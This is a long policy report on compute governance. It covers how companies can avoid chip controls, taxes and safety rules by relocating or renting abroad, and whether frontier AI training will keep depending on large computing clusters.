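### Renting in third countries

The clearest evidence of movement comes from Chinese companies, which responded to the chip controls by renting chips abroad. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres, and that such training had increased after the United States restricted the H20 chip that April. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives of training data, and used about 300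 rented servers with Nvidia chips.

At the usual eight chips per server, that is 2,400 chips. If they were H100s, their combined TPP was 38 million, about three times the licensing threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access. The *Journal* also reported on a cluster in Jakarta, intended for a Shanghai company, of about 2,300 Blackwell chips, whose combined TPP would be roughly seven times the threshold. More recently, *The New York Times* alleged that Alibaba had, through another operator, used Nvidia chips in a data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL. YTL calls the allegations speculative, according to *Trump Threatens "Tremendous Tax" On US Companies Building AI Data Centres Overseas*.

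These cases show that the practice exists but are a poor guide to its total size. Journalists found clusters of a few thousand chips, while leading American developers train on a hundred thousand or more. Megaspeed alone bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips, though investigators have not determined who used them. Better figures may come in February 2027, when data centres that already rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies must have licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security should learn from their applications how many chips are involved, at least at sites whose owners apply.

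The Chinese companies avoided the controls by renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia, which had spare capacity and no rule against renting to them. An American developer could in principle avoid a state's safety law the same way, since the November rule does not restrict what Norway's data centres rent to OpenAI. But American developers mostly need far larger clusters, and a law that applies to the developer, such as California's, may also cover its training runs in Norway.

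### How much taxes decide

American states have been competing for data centres for almost two decades, mainly by exempting servers from sales tax. Researchers can use these exemptions to estimate how many data centres would have gone elsewhere without them.

JLARC's 2019 study judged the exemption "relatively effective". Data-centre companies told the auditors that incentives were among their top four considerations, and that the exemption decided between sites with similar costs. The study also estimated that 90 per cent of building would not have happened without the exemption. Georgia's evaluators used that figure in 2022 because they had little data. Three years later they had records of 34 data centres that had used or applied for Georgia's exemption, and a database covering all 50 states. *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025) used these to estimate that Georgia's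 exemption accounted for only 30 per cent of construction.

*Tax Expenditure Evaluation* (2025) repeats the exercise for Minnesota, where the share fell from 50 per cent in 2013 to 24 per cent in 2024, and attributes the fall to neighbouring states offering similar deals. Even if an exemption gives Minnesota little advantage when every neighbour has one, the state could still lose projects by being the only one without it. Justice and Shepherd quote an industry view that incentives may not "seal the deal" but their absence can "kill the deal".

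The newer estimates are more convincing than the 90 per cent figure because they use much more data and rely less on claims by companies that benefit from the exemption. They also suggest that a state can afford to lose some projects. Georgia's exemption cost the state a net $433 million in 2025, even after Justice and Shepherd counted the taxes from the extra construction.

The Tax Foundation takes the opposite view. It calculates that a $1 billion data centre in California would owe $72.6 million in sales tax in its first year, and argues that Wyoming would lose its appeal if it taxed servers too, because other states have the same climate and cheap energy. This argument is plausible for Wyoming but less so for northern Virginia, whose dense fibre network and concentration of customers took decades to develop.

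All these studies compare American states, which share a currency, federal law and export rules. Moving to another country is a bigger step than moving between states, so a federal tax as small as a state sales tax would probably drive away less than 30 per cent of projects. Nobody has tested the effect of a much larger tax.

#### Changing the terms afterwards

Two states have recently raised costs for existing data centres. Virginia's Senate proposed ending the state's data-centre tax exemption in 2027 instead of 2035. In June 2026 legislators kept the exemption but added a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres' electricity, as Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026) reports. The industry's reaction resembled those in Vernon's book. Josh Levi of the Data Center Coalition accused the legislature of "breaking its commitments"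 and said companies would favour more stable states, according to WSLS's *Virginia lawmakers pass budget despite data center controversies* (2026).

Virginia did not ask for very much, though. The state will keep at most $600 million a year from the tax and refund the rest. It reaches that limit at

$600 million ÷ $0.011 ≈ 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours,

or an average load of about 6.2 gigawatts. Beyond that point the industry as a whole can grow without paying more. The exemption saves it about $1.9 billion a year, roughly three times the most the new tax can take. If data centres stay in Virginia, this will therefore say little about how they would respond to a heavy tax.

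Washington state may provide a better test. Around 2008 Yahoo and Microsoft stopped work on expansions there after officials refused them a tax deferral, according to The Seattle Times and ProPublica's *How a tax break for data centers snowballed into one of WA's*. The governor then proposed to refund half the sales tax on replacement servers. In April 2026 the state enacted a law ending a tax exemption for replacement servers at existing data centres from July, according to Uptime Institute's *UII UPDATE 487* (2026). Owners will have to pay the tax when they are deciding where to put their next chips. Most will have made that decision at least once by about 2031.

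### What keeps data centres in place

*Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026) reviews the research on how companies choose data centre sites and ranks power and grid capacity first, with fibre connections close behind and tax incentives well down the list. Large AI sites often need hundreds of megawatts quickly, and few places can supply them. For this reason, *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data* (2026) describes large data centres as "not freely locatable industrial assets".

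Ma also studied power supply in American counties between 2010 and 2024. New generating capacity seems to rise sharply about three years after a county gets its first data centre, although the margin of error is wide enough to include no increase. If that estimate is about right, a company that moves to a place without spare power could wait almost as long as a generation of chips lasts. Some developers avoid the wait by building their own gas turbines, but these need permits and fuel too.

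Distance from users matters for some services but hardly at all for training. A signal takes at least 60 milliseconds to travel from Oslo to Virginia and back. That delay could disrupt a trading system, but someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer would not notice it, and a training run has no users. In its 2024 report, JLARC expects that remote parts of Virginia could attract AI training even if they are too far from customers for other work. Safety regulators want to monitor training more than any other activity, and it is one of the easiest to place in another country that has enough power.

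Staff do little to tie a data centre to its location. JLARC was told that a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers. The researchers who design the models are harder to move, but they don't have to live near the chips. OpenAI's staff in San Francisco can run a cluster in Texas or Norway. A rule that applies where a developer has its offices is therefore harder to avoid than one that applies where it has its chips.

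In September 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California because of the attorney general's scrutiny of the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave, and the following month the attorney general announced that the company had committed to staying in the state.

### Local votes and grid approvals

Companies need permission to build data centres, which gives towns and utilities some control. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was a small town in North Dakota. Over a longer period, voters favoured limits in 53 of 54 measures, according to a Ballotpedia count reported in IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres*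 (2026).

Most of these measures fall well short of a ban. Despite its title, The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counts at least six outright bans. One Kansas measure prohibits for ten years any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Midwestern measures usually limited electrical demand, typically to 25 megawatts. That limit barely affects an ordinary data centre but rules out a frontier cluster. A site with 20,000 H100s would exceed it, and the seven gigawatts planned for OpenAI's Stargate would need 280 sites of the permitted size.

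The voters were concerned about electricity bills, water, noise and farmland. Their measures don't require anyone to report what is trained at a data centre, and a company that one town rejects can try the next. President Trump has said that projects Texas or California refuses will go to West Virginia, according to Business Today's *‘Tremendous tax’*. A single vote therefore does little to control AI development, but dozens of votes leave companies with fewer alternative sites. The Straits Times' *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies that build AI* reports that Google and Meta have responded by promising host communities more money and openness.

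The limits also give states more leverage to tax or inspect existing data centres. State law often protects projects that already have approval, and The National Law Review expects these sites to become more valuable because competitors will find it harder to build new ones. Owners will therefore be slower to abandon them, which makes Levi's warning less credible.

A site with planning permission still needs electricity. Texas has paused grid approvals, and such a pause can stop a project without any vote on data centres. A 2025 Texas law makes customers seeking 75 megawatts or more disclose whether they are seeking the same supply at another site, which helps officials tell real demand from speculative requests. The law also provides for large new users to reduce their consumption in a grid emergency. Officials could not use this provision to stop a dangerous training run, but it shows that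 a state can make interruptible service a condition of connection.

Malaysia is using its position as a host to get information. Officials there plan to collect figures on chip imports and power use, and could check one against the other. Sastry and colleagues estimate that 20,000 H100s draw about 25 megawatts before cooling, so a site that declares 5,000 should draw a little over 6 megawatts. If its meter reads 20, it either has undeclared chips or uses the electricity for something else. Since July 2025, Malaysia has also required 30 days' notice before anyone exports American AI chips.

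A government that wants access to a cluster's usage records should make this a condition of the original permit, before construction starts. *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain* argues that investment treaties now protect foreign investors from the renegotiations Vernon described, so a government needs to get the first contract right.

### Withholding products

A developer can also avoid a country's rules by not offering its products there. Developers have done this several times in Europe, mostly temporarily. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. It restored the service four weeks later with more privacy information and an age check. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the coming AI Act, but within days he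 said it had no plans to leave.

Apple announced in June 2024 that it would delay its AI features in the EU because of competition rules, and introduced them there the following spring. Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its next models that could handle images in the EU, and later wrote the exclusion into their licences. Europeans can still download the models once they are published, but the licences would deter a large company from building a product on them.

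These disputes were mainly about privacy and competition, so they are only indirect evidence about safety rules. None of the companies is known to have moved its research out of Europe as a result. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell their best models there, have signed the EU's code of practice. A smaller market would have less influence over developers, because they could give up their customers there without losing much.

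### Rules that apply wherever the chips are

A government can avoid much of the problem of relocation by basing its rules on who owns a company or where it sells, because those rules still apply if the company moves its data centres.

| Remedy | What brings a company under the rule | Points of oversight it would help | How a company could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent-company test | The location of its ultimate parent's headquarters | Chip supply, cloud contracts, safety regulation | Move the headquarters or sell control |
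| Tax where the service is sold | Revenue from local customers | Taxation of compute | Give up those customers, or persuade its home government to retaliate |
| Market-access rule | Offering a model to local customers | Safety regulation, and public ownership if shares are a condition of entry | Withhold the model |
| Common minimum rules | Activity in any participating state or country | Safety regulation, taxation of compute, chip supply | Go to a place that has not joined |
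| US tax on overseas data centres | Building abroad as an American company | Taxation of compute, cloud contracts | Rent from a foreign company |

#### Parent companies

The November 2026 rule already uses a parent-company test for Chinese customers. Anthropic adopted a similar test for its sales in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese companies.

A parent-company test works well for large, established companies and less well for start-ups. Manus, which makes AI agents and began in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. A new American developer could settle in London before a strict law applied to it. The test would still be useful for American safety regulation because it would cover training runs that OpenAI or Anthropic carried out on rented chips abroad, though officials would need the foreign cloud provider's records to verify them.

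#### Taxes on local sales

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country such as the United Kingdom that uses foreign-owned AI. British companies pay a licence fee to the foreign owner, and most of that income leaves the country. In the simulation, taxes on corporate profits, robots, compute or tokens collect little of it. A tax on AI revenue earned in Britain, or a charge on the licence fee as it leaves, collects much more because neither depends on where the servers are.

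The result follows largely from Wossnig's assumption that AI profits are paid as a fee to a foreign owner. That assumption is sensible for Britain but not for the United States, where most of the owners live. The surcharge that Irwin and colleagues propose would also avoid much of the criticism of token taxes, because customers would owe it to their own country's government. But a tax only on domestic providers makes foreign models relatively cheaper, an objection that Wossnig quotes from critics of Cuban's proposal.

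American retaliation is the main obstacle. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes. There were at least 18 such countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants digital taxes on U.S. services axed worldwide*. Canada had dropped its digital services tax that June after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Foreign oil companies used a similar tactic to defeat Canada's National Energy Program in the 1980s. Eden and colleagues report that the companies enlisted the US government, moved rigs out of the country and cancelled new investments.

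#### Market access and common minimums

Market-access rules such as the EU's AI Act don't weaken over time in the way Vernon described. A company that has built a data centre has lost its strongest threat, but it wants to keep selling every year, so the regulator keeps its influence. These rules help safety regulation most, but they do little about a developer with no sales in the country or a model that its developer uses only internally.

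Common minimum rules reduce the reward for moving. Suppose two neighbouring states each expect 100 data-centre projects, and either would lose 30 by ending its tax exemption alone, as in the Georgia estimate. If both end their exemptions, companies can't keep one by moving next door, so most of the 60 projects at risk stay, though each state would still hesitate to act first.

States have recently begun to move in the same direction without a formal agreement. Twenty-eight of the 38 states with data centre incentives considered cutting them in 2026, according to Georgia CEO's *Bloomberg Tax Report Examines Growing Debate Over State Data Center Tax Incentives* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have similar frontier safety laws, which already act as a common minimum.

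The closest international precedent for a common compute tax is the 15 per cent minimum tax on large multinationals, which more than 130 countries accepted in 2021. If a subsidiary pays only 5 per cent where it operates, its parent's country can collect the other 10, so the subsidiary saves no tax by being there. Governments could apply the same principle to compute. But in January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt American groups from the main provisions. American groups own most of the world's AI chips, so a common compute tax without the United States would apply mainly to companies that own a minority of them.

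#### Trump's threatened tax

On 20 November 2026 Trump said that American companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built AI data centres in other countries. He gave no rate, named no law that would let him impose the tax, and had not told his own officials. Congress holds the power to tax, and the Supreme Court ruled earlier that year that the president can't use the main emergency-powers law to impose tariffs (IBTimes UK, *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms Building*, 2026). A tariff would not apply in any case, because a data centre in Finland is not an import.

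TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* lists Google's plans in Finland and Meta's and Anthropic's plans in Canada among those at stake. American companies often build abroad because customers or local laws require data to be kept locally. If the companies could not build abroad, those customers might turn to other suppliers.

If Congress passed such a tax, developers would find it harder to avoid other American measures, such as a domestic compute tax or reporting requirement, by building in a country like Norway. But the tax would apply only to American builders, so YTL could still build in Malaysia and rent to any customer its chip licence allowed. The tax would also push companies to build in the United States at a time when American towns are refusing them permission.

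If Google built in Virginia instead of Finland, that could work against Trump's stated purpose of keeping China from using the chips. The November rule requires a licence to rent a Chinese company a large cluster in Finland, but not one in Virginia, so the government would lose that control unless Congress also passed the Remote Access Security Act.

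## Will frontier AI keep depending on large computing clusters?

Chip controls, cloud checks and compute taxes all rely on frontier developers needing very large clusters. A developer that needs 100,000 chips has few places to go, even if it dislikes the local rules, whereas one that needs 500 could use almost any data centre. These measures would be much less effective if developers could get the same results with far less compute, or with compute scattered over many small sites. Safety laws would also become less effective, because training compute determines which models they cover.

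Some advocates acknowledge that their proposals assume frontier AI will keep depending on large computing clusters. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed an international AI agency backed by control of chip supplies, but added that such plans would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly or distributed training advanced. Both have happened since, though the largest clusters have also kept growing.

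### The growth of clusters

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is five times the American states' threshold and 25 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Later runs may well have been larger, but developers now disclose too little to confirm it.

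Part of this growth came from training for longer. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have grown longer by about 1.4 times a year, and expects them to reach nine months around 2027. Beyond that length, a developer would usually do better to start later with newer chips and methods. To sustain the same growth, developers will then have to use more chips at once, which makes their clusters easier to notice.

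The biggest sites are also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of about 3.3 times a year. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* hold an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. A small inspectorate could therefore cover that share if host governments gave it access.

### Three estimates of efficiency gains

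While clusters grow, the compute needed for any given result falls. Researchers disagree about how fast. The main estimates are that it falls each year by a factor of about 3, 6, or 16 to 60.

The lowest estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took a formula that predicts a model's errors from its number of parameters and amount of training data. They modified it so that each parameter and each piece of data counts for more in later years, then fitted it to real models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that, across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, which most people round to 3, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1.8 to 6.3. The estimate covers only pretraining, the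 stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the later training that improves reasoning.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability. They assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained by the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of

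e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 a year.

The weak point is k, which is estimated from three families of Meta's Llama models. The two older families give a value of 4 or 5 times a year, and the newest gives about 20. Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1 to 50.

The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. The post groups models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten tests. In each group, it fits a line through the models that reached the score with less compute than any before. On the median line, the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year. An average that gives more weight to the lines the author trusts puts the factor at about 60.

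The slopes of those lines range from a factor of 2 a year to about 30,000. A critic in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took this range as a sign that the method is unreliable, and pointed out that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on tests. The author forecasts a lower rate, a factor of 20 a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. The critic agreed that a factor of 3 a year is too low for developers catching up with an earlier result.

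Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews published estimates of how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability is falling, and settles on about 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. Epoch AI suspects that most of the gain comes from better training data and some from scale itself. In experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If large runs gain most from new methods, small developers gain less than the averages suggest. But the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, far smaller than any run a regulator would care about.

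### A result that took 10²⁶ FLOP

If a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP today, training an equally capable model after two years of efficiency gains would take 10²⁶ FLOP divided by the square of the annual rate. The last column shows how long that later run would take on 757 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. Under the November 2026 rule, 757 H100s is the most a foreign data centre can rent to restricted companies without a licence.

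| Annual efficiency gain | Compute needed after two years (FLOP) | Time on 757 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | More than ten years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 14 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | Three and a half months |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10²³ | 15 days |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²² | About a day |

At a rate of 3 times a year, the model's training compute is still just above the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. At 6 times a year it is well below that threshold, and at 60 times it is also below the EU's lower threshold of 10²³.

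Compute also gets cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. The original run would cost $140 million to $210 million at the rents assumed earlier. Two years later, with compute getting cheaper at that rate, an equivalent run would cost $9 million to $14 million if efficiency tripled each year, and $2.3 million to $3.5 million if it increased sixfold each year.

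*The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that governments would have to keep lowering their thresholds, and that developers could eventually train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If one consumer graphics chip were enough to train such a model, governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible. Belfield instead expects thresholds to rise, so that they cover only a few frontier developers.

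A compute threshold meant to catch models at a fixed level of danger has to fall as training becomes more efficient, while one meant to single out frontier models has to rise with the largest training runs. If both started at 10²⁶ FLOP, the first would fall to 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years if efficiency improved threefold a year, and the second would rise to 2.5 × 10²⁷ if the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year. The second would then be 225 times the first, so a legislature that wants to serve both purposes needs two thresholds.

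### Getting there first and catching up

Leading developers use all the chips they can get, and have used efficiency gains to train better models rather than to buy fewer chips. If a developer's compute grows fivefold each year and its methods become three times as efficient, it can train a model each year that would have taken fifteen times the previous year's compute with the previous year's methods. Frontier models can therefore keep requiring the largest clusters even as the previous year's results become cheap to reproduce.

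Catching up is easier because the later developer knows that the result is possible and may have read how someone else got it. It can also train its model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of a larger model's abilities and took about 3 per cent as much compute to train. The 3 per cent figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model, which distillation requires.

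The estimates also allow a rough calculation of how much time chip controls buy. If a rival has 1/R of the compute that a result first took, and efficiency improves r times a year, the rival can match the result after

log R ÷ log r years.

A rival with a hundredth of the compute would match a capability after 4.2 years if the compute needed for it falls by a factor of 3 each year, 2.6 years if the factor is 6, 1.7 years if it is 16, and 1.1 years if it is 60. The delay is shorter if the rival's own supply of compute is growing. Advocates of chip controls can therefore reasonably promise a delay of a year or more, but they have little basis for promising to keep a capability out of a country permanently.

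Automated research could shorten the delay. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) starts from training efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, about a 6.3-fold increase each year, and examines whether AI systems that do research would speed up that growth. If they did, the companies with the most chips would probably benefit first, because they could run the most automated researchers.

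### Published weights

Someone who downloads a model's weights gets a trained model without paying to train it, so the lag between the best closed and open-weight models matters as much as the cost of repeating a training run.

No single number describes that lag in 2026. Epoch AI estimated it at about a year in late 2024 and, using a broader index of tests, at an average of about three months in October 2025. The later estimate predates the models of 2026, and a small gap in test scores can hide a larger one in everyday work. Covenant-72B, an open-weight model that volunteers trained over the internet and released in March 2026, lags much further. It performs about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, which came out in July 2023, so it was 32 months behind even that model.

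Once a strong model's weights are public, controls on training chips come too late for that model. DeepSeek's V3, stored at 8 bits per parameter, takes up 671 gigabytes and fits on one server with eight H200s. Such a server has about 1 per cent of the computing power that the November rule lets restricted companies rent at one site. Serving millions of customers would still take thousands of chips, so chip controls and cloud contracts can limit how widely people use the model, but they can't stop a determined group from running it.

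The other points of oversight have a similar problem. A compute tax could apply to the original training run but would miss most later use on private machines. A government with a veto over a developer could block publication, but the veto would have no effect afterwards. Safety regulation can help most here because it can require tests before publication, but a developer in a country without such a law could still publish an equally capable model a few months later.

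### Training across many sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between two developments that people often confuse. In distributed training, a large company links several of its own data centres for a single training run. In decentralised training, many owners cooperate over the internet and nobody controls all the machines.

Companies have already trained several frontier models in more than one data centre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* models a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The network would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of building the data centres. Epoch still expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can get enough power, because one site is simpler to run.

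Officials would have little trouble finding such sites, because each would draw at least 300 megawatts. Accounting for a whole training run would be harder, because an inspector at one site would see only a fraction of it and a company could spread the rest over several jurisdictions. The November rule deals with this by counting linked data centres together, and a safety law could do the same.

Decentralised runs are much harder to supervise but also much smaller. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe theirs as the largest so far. Anyone with suitable chips could join. Participants trained separately for a while and then exchanged compressed updates. The model has 72 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives

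6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

Grok 4 took about a thousand times as much computing power to train as Covenant-72B. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, estimates that Covenant-72B used about 160 chips at a time, while frontier developers use tens or hundreds of thousands. Another group has since announced a run for a larger model, which Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* reached about 65 per cent of the training speed of an equivalent data centre. But that figure comes from an early run, and a model with more parameters does not necessarily take more computing power if it is trained on less data.

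Decentralized training projects are still small compared with frontier runs, but their compute has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). If that continued and frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch does not expect this to happen this decade, because the organisers would have to attract an enormous number of chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project in history, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4.

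Decentralised training threatens rules tied to a fixed level of danger more than it threatens oversight of the frontier, because efficiency gains also help volunteers, who could reach an old frontier result without ever matching the newest clusters. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports the worry that governments would lose track of who has enough computing power to train frontier models. Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200s, which are among the most tightly controlled chips. A register of chip owners would therefore still list the participants, though it would not show that they were working together.

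### From training to use

Developers now use more of their compute for reinforcement learning, where most of the computation goes into generating attempts at a problem. Generating these attempts is much like ordinary use of the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers can also improve a model's answers after training by using more compute when it runs.

Running a large number of capable agents requires chips every day, which makes control of chips more valuable in one respect. A May 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* found that demand for tokens was apparently growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If a cloud provider cuts off a company running agents, the activity stops immediately, whereas a developer cut off after training still has the model.

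But the same shift makes a training threshold less informative, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips reach 5 to 20 per cent of their full speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35 per cent in pretraining. A cluster of 20,000 H100s running for 90 days performs 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 per cent of full speed, but only 1.5 × 10²⁵ at 10 per cent. Most of the cost is the same, and a rule based on chip-hours would treat the two runs alike.

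The machines that generate attempts also don't have to be in one place. INTELLECT-2, a decentralised project that Epoch AI describes, used about four times as much compute to generate attempts as to update the model. Officials who look only for one tightly connected cluster could miss most of the compute in a run like that.

According to Epoch's study of spending, final training runs account for only a minority of developers' research compute. Experiments take up much of the rest, and a compute threshold for a single model doesn't count them. A company could spend heavily on finding a better way to train models, then use it to train one that falls below the threshold. If a customer lets that model work for longer, it might also give better answers than a larger model that answers at once.

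Officials also cannot assume that a large cluster belongs to a frontier developer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, across research, training and serving customers. A threshold based on a company's total chip-hours would cover experiments, reinforcement learning and model use, but it would also include companies that only run other people's models, and those companies would need different duties.

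### Tests that would narrow the range

A public laboratory could run a much better experiment than the existing ones. It could take a published training method from 2020 and one from 2026, pair each with old and new training data, and train models on the four combinations using 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. The results would show how much of the gain comes from data and whether it grows with scale. The twelve runs would take about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than six days on all of Europe's JUPITER machine, or $6 million to $9 million of rented H100s. The laboratory could not test methods that developers keep secret, so it might underestimate progress at the frontier.

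To track how quickly other developers could catch up, the most useful record would be the least compute needed each year to produce a fixed set of dangerous abilities. A government institute could keep the test questions private so that developers could not tune their models to them. It would need trustworthy compute figures, including the compute behind any larger model whose answers a developer had copied. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 3 each year, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would be ten times too high after about two years. If it fell by a factor of 16 each year, that would take about ten months, and few legislatures revise a law that quickly.

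One forecast of falling compute needs is already due to be checked. DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp in September 2025, and the model took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The critic of MIRI's post predicted that by September 2026 someone would match its test score with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thirteenth as much, and the post's author expected much the same.

The evidence that frontier AI can do without large clusters would be stronger if a developer with a tenth of its rivals' compute reached an important result before any of them, and an outsider had checked its records. Reproducing old results cheaply does not show whether work at the frontier still needs large clusters. For decentralised training, the equivalent evidence would be a training run over the internet that used a tenth, rather than a thousandth, as much compute as the largest frontier run of the same year.
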